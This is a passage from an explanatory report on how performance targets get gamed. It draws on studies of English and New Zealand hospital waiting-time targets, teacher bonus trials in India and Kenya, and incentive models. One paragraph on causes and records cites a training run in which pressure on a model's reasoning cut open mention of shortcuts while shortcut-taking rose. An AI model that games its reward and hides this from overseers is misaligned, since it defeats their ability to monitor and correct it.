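| Length of hospital stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 points lower (average 1.7%) |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 points lower (average 15.8%) |
| Deaths within 30 days, all emergencies | No significant change |

It is unclear whether urgent patients had to wait longer. The share of urgent cases admitted within two weeks fell by about 2 percentage points in England relative to Scotland, but this gap had begun to open before the new regime.

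The falls in deaths are hard to attribute to the targets. Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the limit unless it treated them within three months. If the targets had saved lives, deaths should probably have fallen more at hospitals under greater pressure, but they found no significant link between pressure and deaths in either direction. This is better evidence that the targets did no serious harm than that they made hospital care safer.

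Hospitals changed their behaviour under pressure. For each extra percentage point of patients at risk of breaching the limit, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, an increase of just under 1 per cent. It also suspended about 2 per cent more patients and removed nearly 3 per cent more from the waiting list. Removing a patient can be legitimate, for example if another hospital has already treated them, but it also helps the hospital meet its target.

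Propper and colleagues concluded that these practices probably did not harm patients, or were too rare to affect overall results. But their measures of harm cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so they exclude anyone a hospital took off the list and never operated on.

### The comparison with Wales

Besley and colleagues compared England with Wales, where health spending grew at a similar rate but managers believed that missing a target would bring their hospital extra money. They had figures for each trust at the end of every quarter from June 1999 to March 2006, so they could compare each trust with itself before and after a new limit.

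For a typical English trust, the 18-month, 15-month and 12-month limits each eliminated the waits they prohibited. The nine-month limit cut the number of people waiting between nine and 12 months by 67 per cent. When Besley and colleagues included progress in the two years before that limit took effect, the reduction was nearly 100 per cent.

Besley and colleagues also found that more people in England had been waiting between three and nine months after the 18-month and 15-month limits came in, a harmful effect that the comparison with Scotland had barely shown. They concluded that hospitals had treated the longest waiters first and left others waiting until they approached the limit. They estimate that without this increase, the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter. The difference had disappeared by the fourth year.

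Reshuffling may not explain the whole increase in the number of people with shorter waits. Propper and colleagues found that English hospitals had added 7 or 8 per cent more patients to their lists relative to Scotland, which would also raise that number.

### Four hours in the emergency department

England also set a target for accident and emergency departments. From 2004 hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival, and in November 2010 the government lowered this to 95 per cent. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined all 155 English hospital trusts with such departments. They found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006, and no evidence of the gaming, or the neglect of unmeasured care, that critics had predicted.

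A smaller study of the same years, by Mason and colleagues, was less encouraging. It followed 15 English departments and is described in *New Zealand’s emergency department target* (Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues, 2017). The median stay fell between 2003 and 2004 and then stopped falling, while the share of patients who stayed no more than four hours continued to rise, so after the first year the official figure no longer tracked improvement in the typical patient's stay in these departments. Among patients who needed a hospital bed, the median stay grew longer each year.

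#### Estimating the effect from a spike

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to major English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The target applied throughout the country, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began, so they had nothing to compare England with. But far more patients left just before four hours than just after, and they could use this spike to estimate the target's effect. Economists call the method bunching estimation. It has four steps:

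1. Count the patients who left in each ten-minute interval after arrival.
2. Choose a window of time within which the target could have changed when patients left.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window and extend it across the window, to estimate how many patients would have left in each interval without the target.
4. Compare the recorded stays with those that the curve predicts.

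The curve was a polynomial, with w standing for minutes since arrival:

number of patients = β₀ + β₁w + β₂w² + … + β₁₀w¹⁰

Gruber and colleagues started the window at 180 minutes, where the counts began to change sharply. They ended it at 400 minutes so that the number of extra patients before four hours matched the number missing afterwards. Within the window, the target shortened the average stay by 19 minutes, or 8 per cent. Some patients in the window would have left when they did anyway, so those the target affected saved more than 19 minutes on average.

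The method assumes that the target did not change the length of stays outside the window. This assumption would fail if, for example, doctors had neglected patients with quick problems to attend to those approaching four hours. Gruber and colleagues checked how long new patients stayed when many others in the department were close to the limit. New patients who would normally leave within three hours had no unusual delay, but those who would normally stay longer did. Doctors were therefore giving priority to patients about to breach the target, but only at the expense of others inside the window.

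The estimate covers only the immediate effect of the four-hour limit. Hospitals had also hired staff and installed computer systems to meet the target, but the method assumes they would have done so anyway.

#### Separating sicker patients from changed treatment

Estimating the effect on deaths is harder. Patients who stay longer are usually sicker, so when the target moves some of them from the fifth hour to the fourth, the death rate among fourth-hour patients should rise even if the target has harmed nobody. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate they would expect from this change in the mix of patients alone:

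expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left before four hours anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients who would have left later)

Here ρ is the share of patients expected to leave after three to four hours without the target. The target's effect is the difference between the actual share and ρ.

To take invented numbers, suppose 700 of 1,000 such patients would have left before four hours anyway, and 2 per cent of people like them die within 30 days. The target moved the other 300 forward, and 5 per cent of people like them die. The expected rate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 per cent. If only 2.5 per cent actually die, the target has reduced deaths by 0.4 points. These were the main results:

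| Outcome | Expected | Effect of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | 37.9% | +4.6 points |
| Tests in the emergency department, per patient | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| Days in hospital, per patient | 2.3 | No significant change |
| Cost over 30 days, per patient | $2,607 | +$129 |
| Deaths within 30 days | About 2.9% | −0.4 points |

The last figure is a 14 per cent fall in mortality. After a year the reduction was about 3 per cent, partly because many more patients had died by then. The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors admitted more people to wards, but the average patient spent no longer in hospital and had no more procedures. Gruber and colleagues concluded that many of the extra admissions were placeholders that ended the recorded wait without leading to much treatment.

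#### Whom did doctors move forward?

The estimate for deaths depends on what Gruber and colleagues call the no-selection assumption. They could not observe how patients whose stays the target shortened would have fared without it, so they assumed that these patients would have had the same death rate as those who still stayed longer than four hours.

To test this, the researchers applied the method to patient characteristics that a hospital cannot change, such as age. If doctors had picked patients more or less at random, the method should find that the target had no effect on these characteristics. It found no significant effect on age or on the share of patients who had arrived by ambulance. The share of men was half a percentage point lower than expected, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers also used age, sex and ambulance arrival to predict each patient's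 risk of dying, and found that the target had no significant effect on this predicted risk.

This is reassuring but not decisive, because those three characteristics accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in deaths. A doctor who has examined a patient knows much more than those three characteristics. If doctors tended to speed up the healthier patients, whose cases were simpler to finish, the method would wrongly attribute their better health to the target. In the invented example, the whole reduction would disappear if the death rate for patients like those moved forward were 3.7 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

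#### Shorter waits or extra admissions

The target shortened waits and increased admissions, and either change could have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by finding patients for whom the target changed one much more than the other.

They first compared 36 groups of diagnoses. For the more dangerous conditions, the target shortened waits by more but did not raise admissions by more, and it prevented more deaths per 100 patients. On its own, this is weak evidence that shorter waits prevented these deaths, because groups with higher initial death rates had more deaths to prevent.

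The second comparison is more convincing. When wards are crowded, doctors have fewer beds for placeholder admissions. The target raised admissions much less on crowded days than on other days, but its effect on waits was about the same. If the extra admissions had been saving lives, the target should have prevented fewer deaths when wards were crowded. Gruber and colleagues found no such pattern. They call the evidence highly suggestive but not proof.

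#### Could the times be false?

Gruber and colleagues doubted that the spike just before four hours came from staff recording false times. Nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than 2 percentage points in 2011–12, and they could easily have avoided penalties by falsifying a few more records. Admissions also jumped at four hours, which suggested that doctors really were making decisions by then.

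Neither point rules out some false entries. Staff may have been willing to alter times only slightly. If they recorded early departures mainly for patients who were waiting for a bed, recorded admissions would jump at four hours even if no decision had changed. Any false times would make the estimated saving of 19 minutes too large. They are less likely to explain the fall in deaths, because patients being admitted to a ward are more likely to die than other patients, so recording them as leaving earlier should have raised the death rate before four hours.

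### How hospitals stopped the clock

Direct evidence shows that some English hospitals gamed the four-hour target. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, describe "ambulance ramping", in which hospitals kept arriving patients in the ambulance so that the clock started later. The recorded stay was then shorter than the real one, and the ambulance could not answer other calls while it waited. Independent audits also found that some departments had falsified arrival or departure times.

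Hamblin and Shuker (2020) write in *Beyond Targets* that, under targets, ambulance response times and emergency department waits in the United Kingdom improved at first, and that people then gamed the figures to make the improvement look larger, which they call "gilding the lily". They also draw on Bevan and Hood's classification, in which "honest triers", who do not manipulate data, can turn into "reactive gamers", who do. Hamblin and Shuker think this happens when staff come to see a target as imposed by officials who do not understand their work.

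In 2009, New Zealand's government introduced its own target, which required public hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. The government published the results every quarter but did not fine hospitals or threaten formal penalties. The health minister put informal pressure on hospitals, for example by telephoning chief executives whose results were poor. No independent body audited the times.

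#### Three signs of gaming

Tenbensel and colleagues used three indicators to look for gaming in four hospitals, which together handled more than a quarter of New Zealand's emergency visits.

The first was rounding. Without it, about 10 per cent of patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes should have exactly 360, the last minute that met the target. At the second hospital in the table below, the share reached 24 per cent in 2011.

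The second was the height of the spike just before six hours, among patients who went on to a ward:

height = a − (b + c) / 2

Here a is the percentage of these patients with a recorded stay of 346 to 360 minutes, b is the percentage in the 15 minutes before, and c is the percentage in the 15 minutes after. If a is 9, b is 4 and c is 2, the height is 6. In 2009 only one hospital had a noticeable, though small, spike. By 2012 the height was about 4 at three of the hospitals and over 8 at the other.

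The spike is a less direct sign of gaming than rounding is, because it also includes patients whom doctors really treated or moved in time. Tenbensel and colleagues use it to measure how many patients staff might have reclassified or moved to meet the target.

The third indicator was the share of patients with a recorded stay of 15 minutes or less, which reached 24 per cent at one hospital in 2012. Family doctors had referred many of these patients, and the hospital sent them straight to a short-stay unit, where staff can observe patients without admitting them to an ordinary ward. This can be good care, but the hospital also counted them as emergency department patients it had dealt with within minutes.

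If 24 of every 100 patients meet the target automatically, a hospital can keep 5 of the other 76 too long and still reach 95 per cent, so it needs to be on time for only 93.4 per cent of the patients its emergency department looks after. At the end of 2012 this hospital reported 97.8 per cent, and leaving out all the very short stays would have lowered that only to about 97.1. The short-stay unit probably helped more by giving the hospital somewhere to keep patients longer without breaching the limit.

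#### Why the hospitals differed

Tenbensel and colleagues combined these indicators with 68 interviews with doctors, nurses and managers. The interviewer had not asked about gaming, but people at all four hospitals described staff recording patients as gone when the patients were still in the department. For example, a nurse or doctor might still be waiting for a porter to take a patient upstairs when a colleague had already removed the patient from the screen. The interviews show that this happened, but not how often.

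| Hospital | Within six hours before the target | Within six hours, late 2012 | Spending on the target, per visit | Signs of gaming, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | $6.44 | Very high |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | $15.14 | Moderate |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | $17.42 | Moderate |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | $32.32 | Very high |

The two hospitals with the most gaming had little else in common. At Hospital 1, a new chief executive put intense pressure on the emergency staff but gave them few extra beds. The staff moved patients into ward corridors or an assessment unit, or took them off the screen. Hospital 4 spent the most and opened a new department with a large short-stay unit in 2011. Its gaming came mainly from senior managers' decisions about how to use that unit and which patients to count.

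Hospital 2 had set its own six-hour target a year before the government did, and had involved the whole hospital. Its staff still stopped the clock early, and one described the practice as unsafe. At Hospital 3, many doctors outside the emergency department saw the target as somebody else's problem. Managers put less pressure on staff, and some clinicians objected to removing patients from the screen because they needed to know who was in the department. Hospital 3 gamed the target less than Hospitals 1 and 4, and was the only one that never came close to meeting it.

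Tenbensel and colleagues found that gaming increased as hospitals approached 95 per cent, although they had expected the worst performers to game the most. This makes sense because a few altered records can lift a hospital at 94 per cent over a fixed threshold, but not one at 60 per cent.

#### When the improvement stopped

In their earlier study, Tenbensel and colleagues checked the official times at the same four hospitals against patients' total stays. The official stay ended when a patient moved to a short-stay unit, whereas the total stay included time in that unit for the three hospitals whose data showed it.

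| Length of stay, in hours | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official median, all four hospitals | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Total median, all four hospitals | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Official 75th percentile, Hospital 4 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Total 75th percentile, Hospital 4 | 12.9 | 9.8 | 12.9 |

Both measures fell until 2010, so the official times correctly indicated that stays were getting shorter. After that, the official median continued to fall while the total median rose slightly. The two trends differed most among Hospital 4's slower cases. A quarter of its patients stayed at least 12.9 hours in 2012, the same as before the target, although the official figures made it look as if long stays had almost halved.

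The total times are an imperfect check because some patients belong in a short-stay unit for medical reasons, and the hospitals could not always separate emergency units from other short-stay wards. The four hospitals also handled 9 per cent more emergency visits in 2012 than in 2010, so keeping the total median almost unchanged was some achievement. But the further improvement in the official figures came largely from moving patients to places where their time was not counted.

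The early gains were real. Hospitals made most of the changes that moved patients through faster, such as quicker assessment and better discharge planning, in 2009 and 2010. Tenbensel and colleagues think that hospitals would probably not have achieved these benefits without the target, and that the balance between benefit and harm worsened as gaming spread.

### What a time near the limit no longer shows

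When hospitals are under strong pressure to meet a time limit, recorded times just below it become hard to interpret. In New Zealand, a patient with a recorded stay of 359 minutes might have gone home, moved to a short-stay bed, or still been in the emergency department. In England, a recorded stay of 239 minutes might mean that a doctor made a good decision quickly or sent the patient to a ward to meet the target. These records cannot reliably show which of two patients near the limit waited longer, or how long either waited for the care they needed.

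Edwards and Black (2023) warn that some of these patients may be worse off, because hospitals may move them just before the four-hour limit to unsuitable accommodation where they could wait longer for treatment. Gruber and colleagues' results suggest that patients near the limit nevertheless benefited on average, so the target could save lives while making the records less informative.

The share of patients within the four-hour limit also loses information because it ignores how far each stay is from the limit. Cutting one stay from 245 minutes to 235 improves the share as much as cutting another from ten hours to three. Once a patient has passed four hours, the hospital can't improve this measure by shortening the rest of the stay.

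An average would avoid this problem, although staff could still lower it by recording false times. NHS England, which runs the health service there, planned to replace the four-hour target with a set of measures that included the average time in the department. According to Patient Safety Learning's *‘Four-hour rush’ continuing at top A&Es*, NHS England tested these measures at 14 trusts for more than two years and largely stopped enforcing the old target. Two health secretaries indicated support for the change, but in 2022 their successor, Thérèse Coffey, announced that the four-hour target would stay. Some of the best-performing departments still had a rush of patients leaving just before four hours. Adrian Boyle, the incoming president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, warned that this could draw doctors away from sicker patients towards those with less serious problems.

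## Teacher bonuses tied to test scores in India and Kenya

Lessons aimed at a test can teach pupils a lot, but school tests are also the usual example of a measure that stops working once people have a reason to raise it. The Texarkana contractors, for instance, taught pupils the answers. Economists have run randomised trials of teacher bonuses to find out how much of the gain in scores reflects real learning. In Andhra Pradesh, India, bonuses for better scores in mathematics and language also raised scores in subjects that earned no bonus. In a similar trial in Kenya, prizes for teachers raised scores on the rewarded exam but not on a separate exam.

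### The Andhra Pradesh trial

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a trial of bonuses in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh that began in 2005. The schools had about three teachers each, and their pupils averaged only 18 per cent on the first mathematics test. A lottery divided 300 schools into three groups of 100. In the first group, each teacher's bonus depended on the average improvement in their own pupils' test scores. In the second, all the teachers in a school received the same bonus, based on the whole school's improvement. The third group received no bonuses.

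In the first year, the formula was

bonus = 500 rupees × (gain in average score, in percentage points, − 5),

with no bonus for a gain of 5 points or less. A teacher whose pupils improved from 30 to 42 per cent would earn 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. The average bonus was meant to be about 3 per cent of annual pay. The first test came just after the summer holiday, when pupils had forgotten some of their work, so the formula ignored the first 5 points of improvement. The second year had no such threshold.

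Every pupil's improvement counted toward the bonus, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark, the way English doctors concentrated on patients near the four-hour limit. A pupil who missed the final test was treated as having made no progress, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak pupils at home.

Teachers had no control over the tests. A testing company, Educational Initiatives, wrote them, and the Azim Premji Foundation, a non-profit, ran the project. Teams of five outsiders went to each school, checked the pupils' identities and marked the papers at a central location the same day. Two cases of cheating were found in the second year, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman left both out of their results.

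After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in schools without bonuses. The average gain of 0.22 would move a median pupil to about the 59th percentile. Two other groups of 100 schools had received an extra teacher or money for materials. These cost more than the bonuses but raised scores by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

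### Checks for teaching to the test

Teachers could have produced these gains by drilling pupils on old test papers or teaching them to guess. Muralidharan and Sundararaman therefore compared different kinds of question. These are the results for the second year, with mathematics and language combined:

| Type of question | Correct answers without bonuses | Increase with bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| New | 32.8% | 3.9 points |
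| Repeated from an earlier test | 42.0% | 4.3 points |
| Open answer | 31.1% | 3.7 points |
| Multiple choice | 39.1% | 4.2 points |

Drilling should have raised scores much more on repeated questions than on new ones, and training in guessing should have raised them much more on multiple-choice questions than on other formats. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The testing company had also included "mechanical" questions, which looked like textbook exercises, and "conceptual" ones, which tested the same skill in an unfamiliar way. In an example from a working paper with the same title, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), the mechanical question asked pupils to multiply 34 by 5, and 43 per cent got it right. The conceptual question asked for the missing number in 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 8 × □. Pupils only had to count the six eights on the left, but just 8 per cent got it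 right. The bonuses raised scores on both kinds of question by almost the same amount.

The most independent check was a set of tests for pupils in grades 3 to 5 in science and social studies, which earned no bonus. In the first year, schools heard about these tests only a week beforehand, and in the second they knew the results would not affect anyone's pay. One teacher usually taught a class every subject, so teachers could easily have moved time from science to arithmetic. Yet after two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies.

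Muralidharan and Sundararaman think that better reading and arithmetic helped pupils in their other subjects. The pupils' progress in mathematics and language accounted statistically for nearly all of their advantage in science and social studies, which suggests that teachers did nothing different in those lessons. Another possible explanation is that pupils became better at taking tests. The gains on open-answer and conceptual questions suggest that this is not the whole explanation, but it could be part of it.

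Selective absence does not seem to explain the gains either. By the end of the second year, about 22 per cent of the original pupils in the schools without bonuses were missing from the tests, compared with 19 per cent in the group-bonus schools and 21 per cent in the individual-bonus schools. The missing pupils had lower earlier scores in all three groups of schools, and their scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

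These checks support the score as a measure of change across many schools, but they do not show that it ranked individual teachers correctly. Pupils who do unusually well one year tend to fall back the next, so the original formula tended to disadvantage teachers who took over high-scoring classes. From the third year, the project instead compared each pupil's score with one predicted from the results of similar pupils in the schools without bonuses.

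### Results after five years

A second lottery chose half of the bonus schools to continue for five years, long enough for one year group to spend all of primary school under the scheme. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011), a working draft, reports that pupils from this year group in individual-bonus schools scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.35 higher in language than pupils in schools without bonuses. They also scored 0.52 higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies.

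The draft also has results for shorter periods, which cover more year groups. The table shows gains in standard deviations:

| Type of bonus | Years under the scheme | Year groups | Mathematics and language | Science | Social studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 3 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Individual | 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Individual | 5 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Group | 3 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
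| Group | 4 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Group | 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

With individual bonuses, gains in the unrewarded subjects were about two-thirds as large as those in the rewarded ones after three and four years, and nearly as large after five. The five-year figures are the least certain, so the four-year results are a safer guide to the size of the effect. The five-year figures come from a single year group, and by then 56 per cent of its pupils in schools without bonuses and about half of those in bonus schools had left or missed the tests. The difference in these losses was not significant, but with so many pupils missing, those who remained in the two groups could differ in ways nobody measured.

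The longer study also found some signs of drilling. After four years, individual bonuses had raised mathematics scores by 8.9 percentage points on repeated questions and 6.3 on new ones, a significant difference. The repeated questions did little to inflate the overall result, since they made up only about a sixth of the total. The gains hardly changed when Muralidharan recalculated them without repeated or multiple-choice questions.

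Group bonuses worked about as well as individual ones in the first year, but less well after that. After five years, none of the group-bonus gains in the table was statistically significant. After the first year, schools with group bonuses did better than schools without bonuses only on repeated questions. It looks as if the metric had begun to fail, although the gains in science and social studies were about as large as those in the rewarded subjects. All the group-bonus estimates are small and imprecise, so they are better evidence that the scheme achieved little than that it distorted the scores.

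### More effort from the teachers who turned up

The bonuses did not improve attendance. On unannounced visits over the five years, inspectors found 27 or 28 per cent of teachers absent in each of the three groups of schools. They also saw no significant difference between the groups in what teachers did in class.

Interviews gave a different picture. Asked an open question about how they had prepared pupils for the tests, teachers gave these answers:

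| Activity | No bonus | Individual bonus | Group bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra homework | 12% | 35% | 32% |
| Extra classwork | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Lessons outside school hours | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| Practice tests | 10% | 29% | 25% |
| Special attention to weaker pupils | 6% | 18% | 15% |

Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that the teachers who were present worked harder. Visitors could easily have missed this, because they came during the school day and mostly before the weeks leading up to the tests. But the evidence comes mainly from teachers' own accounts, which correlated only weakly with their pupils' progress. Teachers who were teaching to the test would also be expected to do some of the activities they reported, such as giving practice tests, so results in the unrewarded subjects are better evidence of real learning than the interviews.

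### Prizes for schools in Kenya

In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied a Kenyan trial that began in 1998 and covered 100 primary schools in two western districts. A Dutch charity chose half of the schools at random for a prize scheme. Each year, 24 of these 50 schools could win, either for high average scores in the district government exams or for the most improvement. Every teacher of grades 4 to 8 in a winning school received a prize such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary.

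The charity also gave pupils its own exams, which had no effect on the prizes. The scheme ran for two years, and Glewwe and colleagues concentrate on the second, when teachers understood it better. The table compares the prize schools with the others:

| Outcome | Second year of prizes | Year after prizes ended |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations | +0.03 |
| Government exam, among pupils who took it | +0.14 | +0.08 |
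| Share of pupils taking the government exam | +7.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Charity's own exam | −0.02 | – |

The formula gave a pupil who missed an exam a score of 15 in most subjects, less than the 25 that guessing would earn. The charity meant this to discourage schools from pushing out weak pupils, but the drop-out rate did not change. Teachers got more of the pupils already enrolled to take the exam. The average score was 38, so an average pupil who took a paper instead of missing it added 23 points to the school's total. Among pupils who took the exam, the average gain was less than 2 points. Glewwe and colleagues calculate that higher participation accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement on the prize formula.

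The rest came from higher exam scores, and better exam technique seems to explain part of that increase. The government exams were almost entirely multiple choice, while the charity's second-year exams mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks. On the harder part of the charity's English exam, pupils in the prize schools gained more on the few multiple-choice questions than on the others. The prize schools also held more preparation sessions outside normal hours, but their teachers were no more likely to come to school or set homework.

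These results are less conclusive than they look. The estimate for the charity's exam has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.14 to +0.11, which barely includes a gain as large as the Indian one in science. The difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant. After the prizes ended, the remaining gain on the government exam was too uncertain to show whether pupils had kept what they had learned. The participation result is firmer and shows that most of the rise in the rewarded measure did not come from better answers.

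### Comparing the two designs

| Feature | Andhra Pradesh | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Cash for each point of improvement | Prizes for the best schools |
| Who shared it | One teacher or the whole school | The whole school |
| Typical value | About 3% of annual pay | About 2 to 4% of annual pay for winners |
| Rewarded test | Written for the trial, run by outsiders | Government exam, often supervised by teachers from other schools |
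| Format | Mostly open answer, with some unfamiliar questions | Almost all multiple choice |
| Pupil who missed the test | Counted as no progress, later as a 5-point loss | Usually scored 15 out of 100 |
| Independent check | Science and social studies | A separate exam, in English and mathematics by the second year |
| Teacher attendance | No change | No change |

The two programmes treated missing pupils differently, which explains much of the difference in the rewarded scores. A Kenyan school could gain a lot by getting one more pupil to take the exam, but an Indian teacher gained little from this unless the pupil had improved.

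Sharing the reward probably mattered too. The Indian trial assigned individual and group bonuses at random, and after two years the gains were 0.28 standard deviations for individual bonuses and 0.15 for group bonuses. This difference may help explain why the Kenyan prizes had a modest effect on exam scores. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of improvement on the charity's exam, because even the smaller gains from group bonuses in India extended to science and social studies.

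The independent checks also had different weaknesses. In India, the unrewarded tests covered new subjects but came from the same project, so test-taking skills could have carried over. In Kenya, the second-year check covered subjects in the government exam but used another format, which made such skills less useful. Glewwe and colleagues suggest this may explain the different results, and propose checking whether the Indian gains outlast the bonuses. The schools that stopped receiving bonuses after three years could show this, but Muralidharan's draft focuses on those that kept receiving them.

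### Paying for attendance as well as scores

Neither scheme paid teachers for attendance, and neither increased it. *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-year test, in 164 Rwandan primary schools, of a contract that scored teachers on their pupils' learning and on their own attendance, lesson preparation and observed teaching. The top-scoring fifth of teachers in each district earned a bonus of about 15 per cent of annual salary. Teachers in the comparison schools all received a smaller fixed payment, so that the two contracts had the same expected cost.

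The measure of learning compared each pupil with others who had started at a similar level, so teachers could benefit from helping pupils of any ability. By the second year, pupils of teachers on the bonus contract scored 0.16 standard deviations higher. Among newly hired teachers, those on the contract had attendance 8 percentage points higher, and observers rated their teaching 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale.

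Teacher attendance can therefore improve when a contract pays for it. But Leaver and colleagues measured learning with tests that also helped decide the bonuses. Scores on those tests rose, and without an unrewarded test it is hard to tell how much of the rise was broader learning.

### Would the Indian result hold elsewhere?

Glewwe and colleagues report that Koretz (2002) estimated that a teacher incentive programme in Kentucky raised results by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined the rewards, but had much smaller effects on an unrewarded test. Drilling could explain the gap, and so could differences in what the two tests covered. Two randomised trials of teacher bonuses, in New York and Tennessee, found no effect on learning.

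Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that bonuses are more likely to help where teachers put in little effort to begin with, because the extra work can then outweigh any shift towards test preparation. An earlier national survey found that, on any given day, a quarter of Indian teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman add that Indian schools already centre on exams, so preparing for a test may not differ much from ordinary good teaching. Both conditions are less likely to hold where teachers already work hard and teach much that the test doesn't cover.

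But low initial effort cannot be enough by itself. About a fifth of Kenyan teachers were also absent, and observers found 27 per cent missing from their classrooms, yet the prizes led mainly to more pupils taking the exam.

The Indian trial also put only moderate pressure on the metric. A bonus of about 3 per cent of pay is a much weaker incentive than the threat of dismissal that English hospital managers faced, and teachers may look harder for shortcuts when more is at stake. Muralidharan expects keeping the tests secure to be the main difficulty in expanding the scheme. The trial sent outside examiners to a few hundred government primary schools, but Andhra Pradesh had more than 60,000.

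## What separates the metrics that held from those that failed

Teachers in Andhra Pradesh and Kenya could earn rewards of similar size, but only the Indian pupils clearly improved on tests that didn't count towards those rewards. In theory, such differences could depend on whether a metric measures a cause of the goal or only a symptom of it, how hard it is to game, and whether its errors are modest or occasionally huge. The cases also differ in how much feedback people got, whether they could recognise the test, and how often somebody renewed it.

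### Causes, symptoms and records

In this diagram, an arrow means that changing one thing changes the next:

```
A cause of the goal:     more staff → time to treatment → survival
A symptom of the goal:   questions in class ← interest → learning
The record of a cause:   recorded time ← time to treatment → survival
```

A hospital that hires staff and treats patients sooner should save more lives, even if its managers only wanted to meet a target. Manheim gives a contrasting example, in which a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and so starts giving marks for questions. The students ask more, but asking questions doesn't itself cause learning in this example, and pointless questions may disrupt the lesson.

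A target for time to treatment has a similar weakness. Officials see only the recorded time, which a nurse can shorten by taking a patient off the screen early, without the patient being treated any sooner. The same thing can happen with AI. In a small training run, pressure against openly discussing shortcuts in a model's written reasoning cut the related words by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

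Whether a metric is a cause or a symptom of the outcome does not reliably predict whether it stays informative. Exam marks are a symptom of knowledge, and ImageNet accuracy of skill at recognising objects, yet both stayed informative in important ways. Time in an emergency department probably affects survival, yet the recorded times became misleading near the four-hour limit. The causal role seems to matter more for whether a target helps. The four-hour target could save lives even though it distorted the records, because some of the staff's responses actually shortened waits.

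A symptom of the goal can also work as a target when the easiest way to change it is to make progress on the goal itself. For example, a pupil who cannot get the questions in advance has to learn some arithmetic to answer them. Judging a metric therefore requires knowing how hard it is to raise the score without real improvement.

### What happens when gaming is cheap

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount for each point of measured performance. The measure may also respond to things the employer does not want, such as manipulation of the accounts. With a single measure, the best contract maximises

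B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

Here t is the worker's effort on each task, B is its value to the employer, and C is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of making pay depend on luck. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r), the payment per point (α) and the variance of the measurement error (σ²).

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, similarly describes a performance measure by two properties. Risk is how much luck affects the measure, and distortion is how much what it rewards differs from what the employer wants. Gaming is mainly a problem of distortion, so a simple example can leave out luck.

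Suppose a worker puts effort w into real work and g into gaming, at a cost of w²/2 + g²/2. Each unit of real work adds 1 to both the score and the goal. Each unit of gaming adds x to the score and takes 0.5 off the goal. The employer pays b per point of score, so the worker maximises

b(w + xg) − w²/2 − g²/2.

The next unit of real work earns b and takes effort worth w, so the worker stops at w = b. The same reasoning gives g = bx for gaming. The score therefore rises by b(1 + x²) and the goal by b(1 − 0.5x).

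| Points of score per unit of gaming (x) | Rise in score | Rise in goal | Rise in goal per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16b | 0.8b | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2b | 0.5b | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10b | −0.5b | −0.05 |

At x = 0.4, the score overstates the improvement by 45 per cent, but most of the improvement it shows is real. At x = 1, the score overstates it by a factor of four. The turning point is x = 2, where the damage from gaming exactly cancels the benefit of the extra work. At x = 3, the score rises more than ever while the goal gets worse.

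The last column also gives the best reward rate for the worker and employer together, if a point of the goal is worth 1. At x = 3 the best rate is below zero, so an employer who cannot charge workers for scoring well should pay a fixed wage.

#### How audits help

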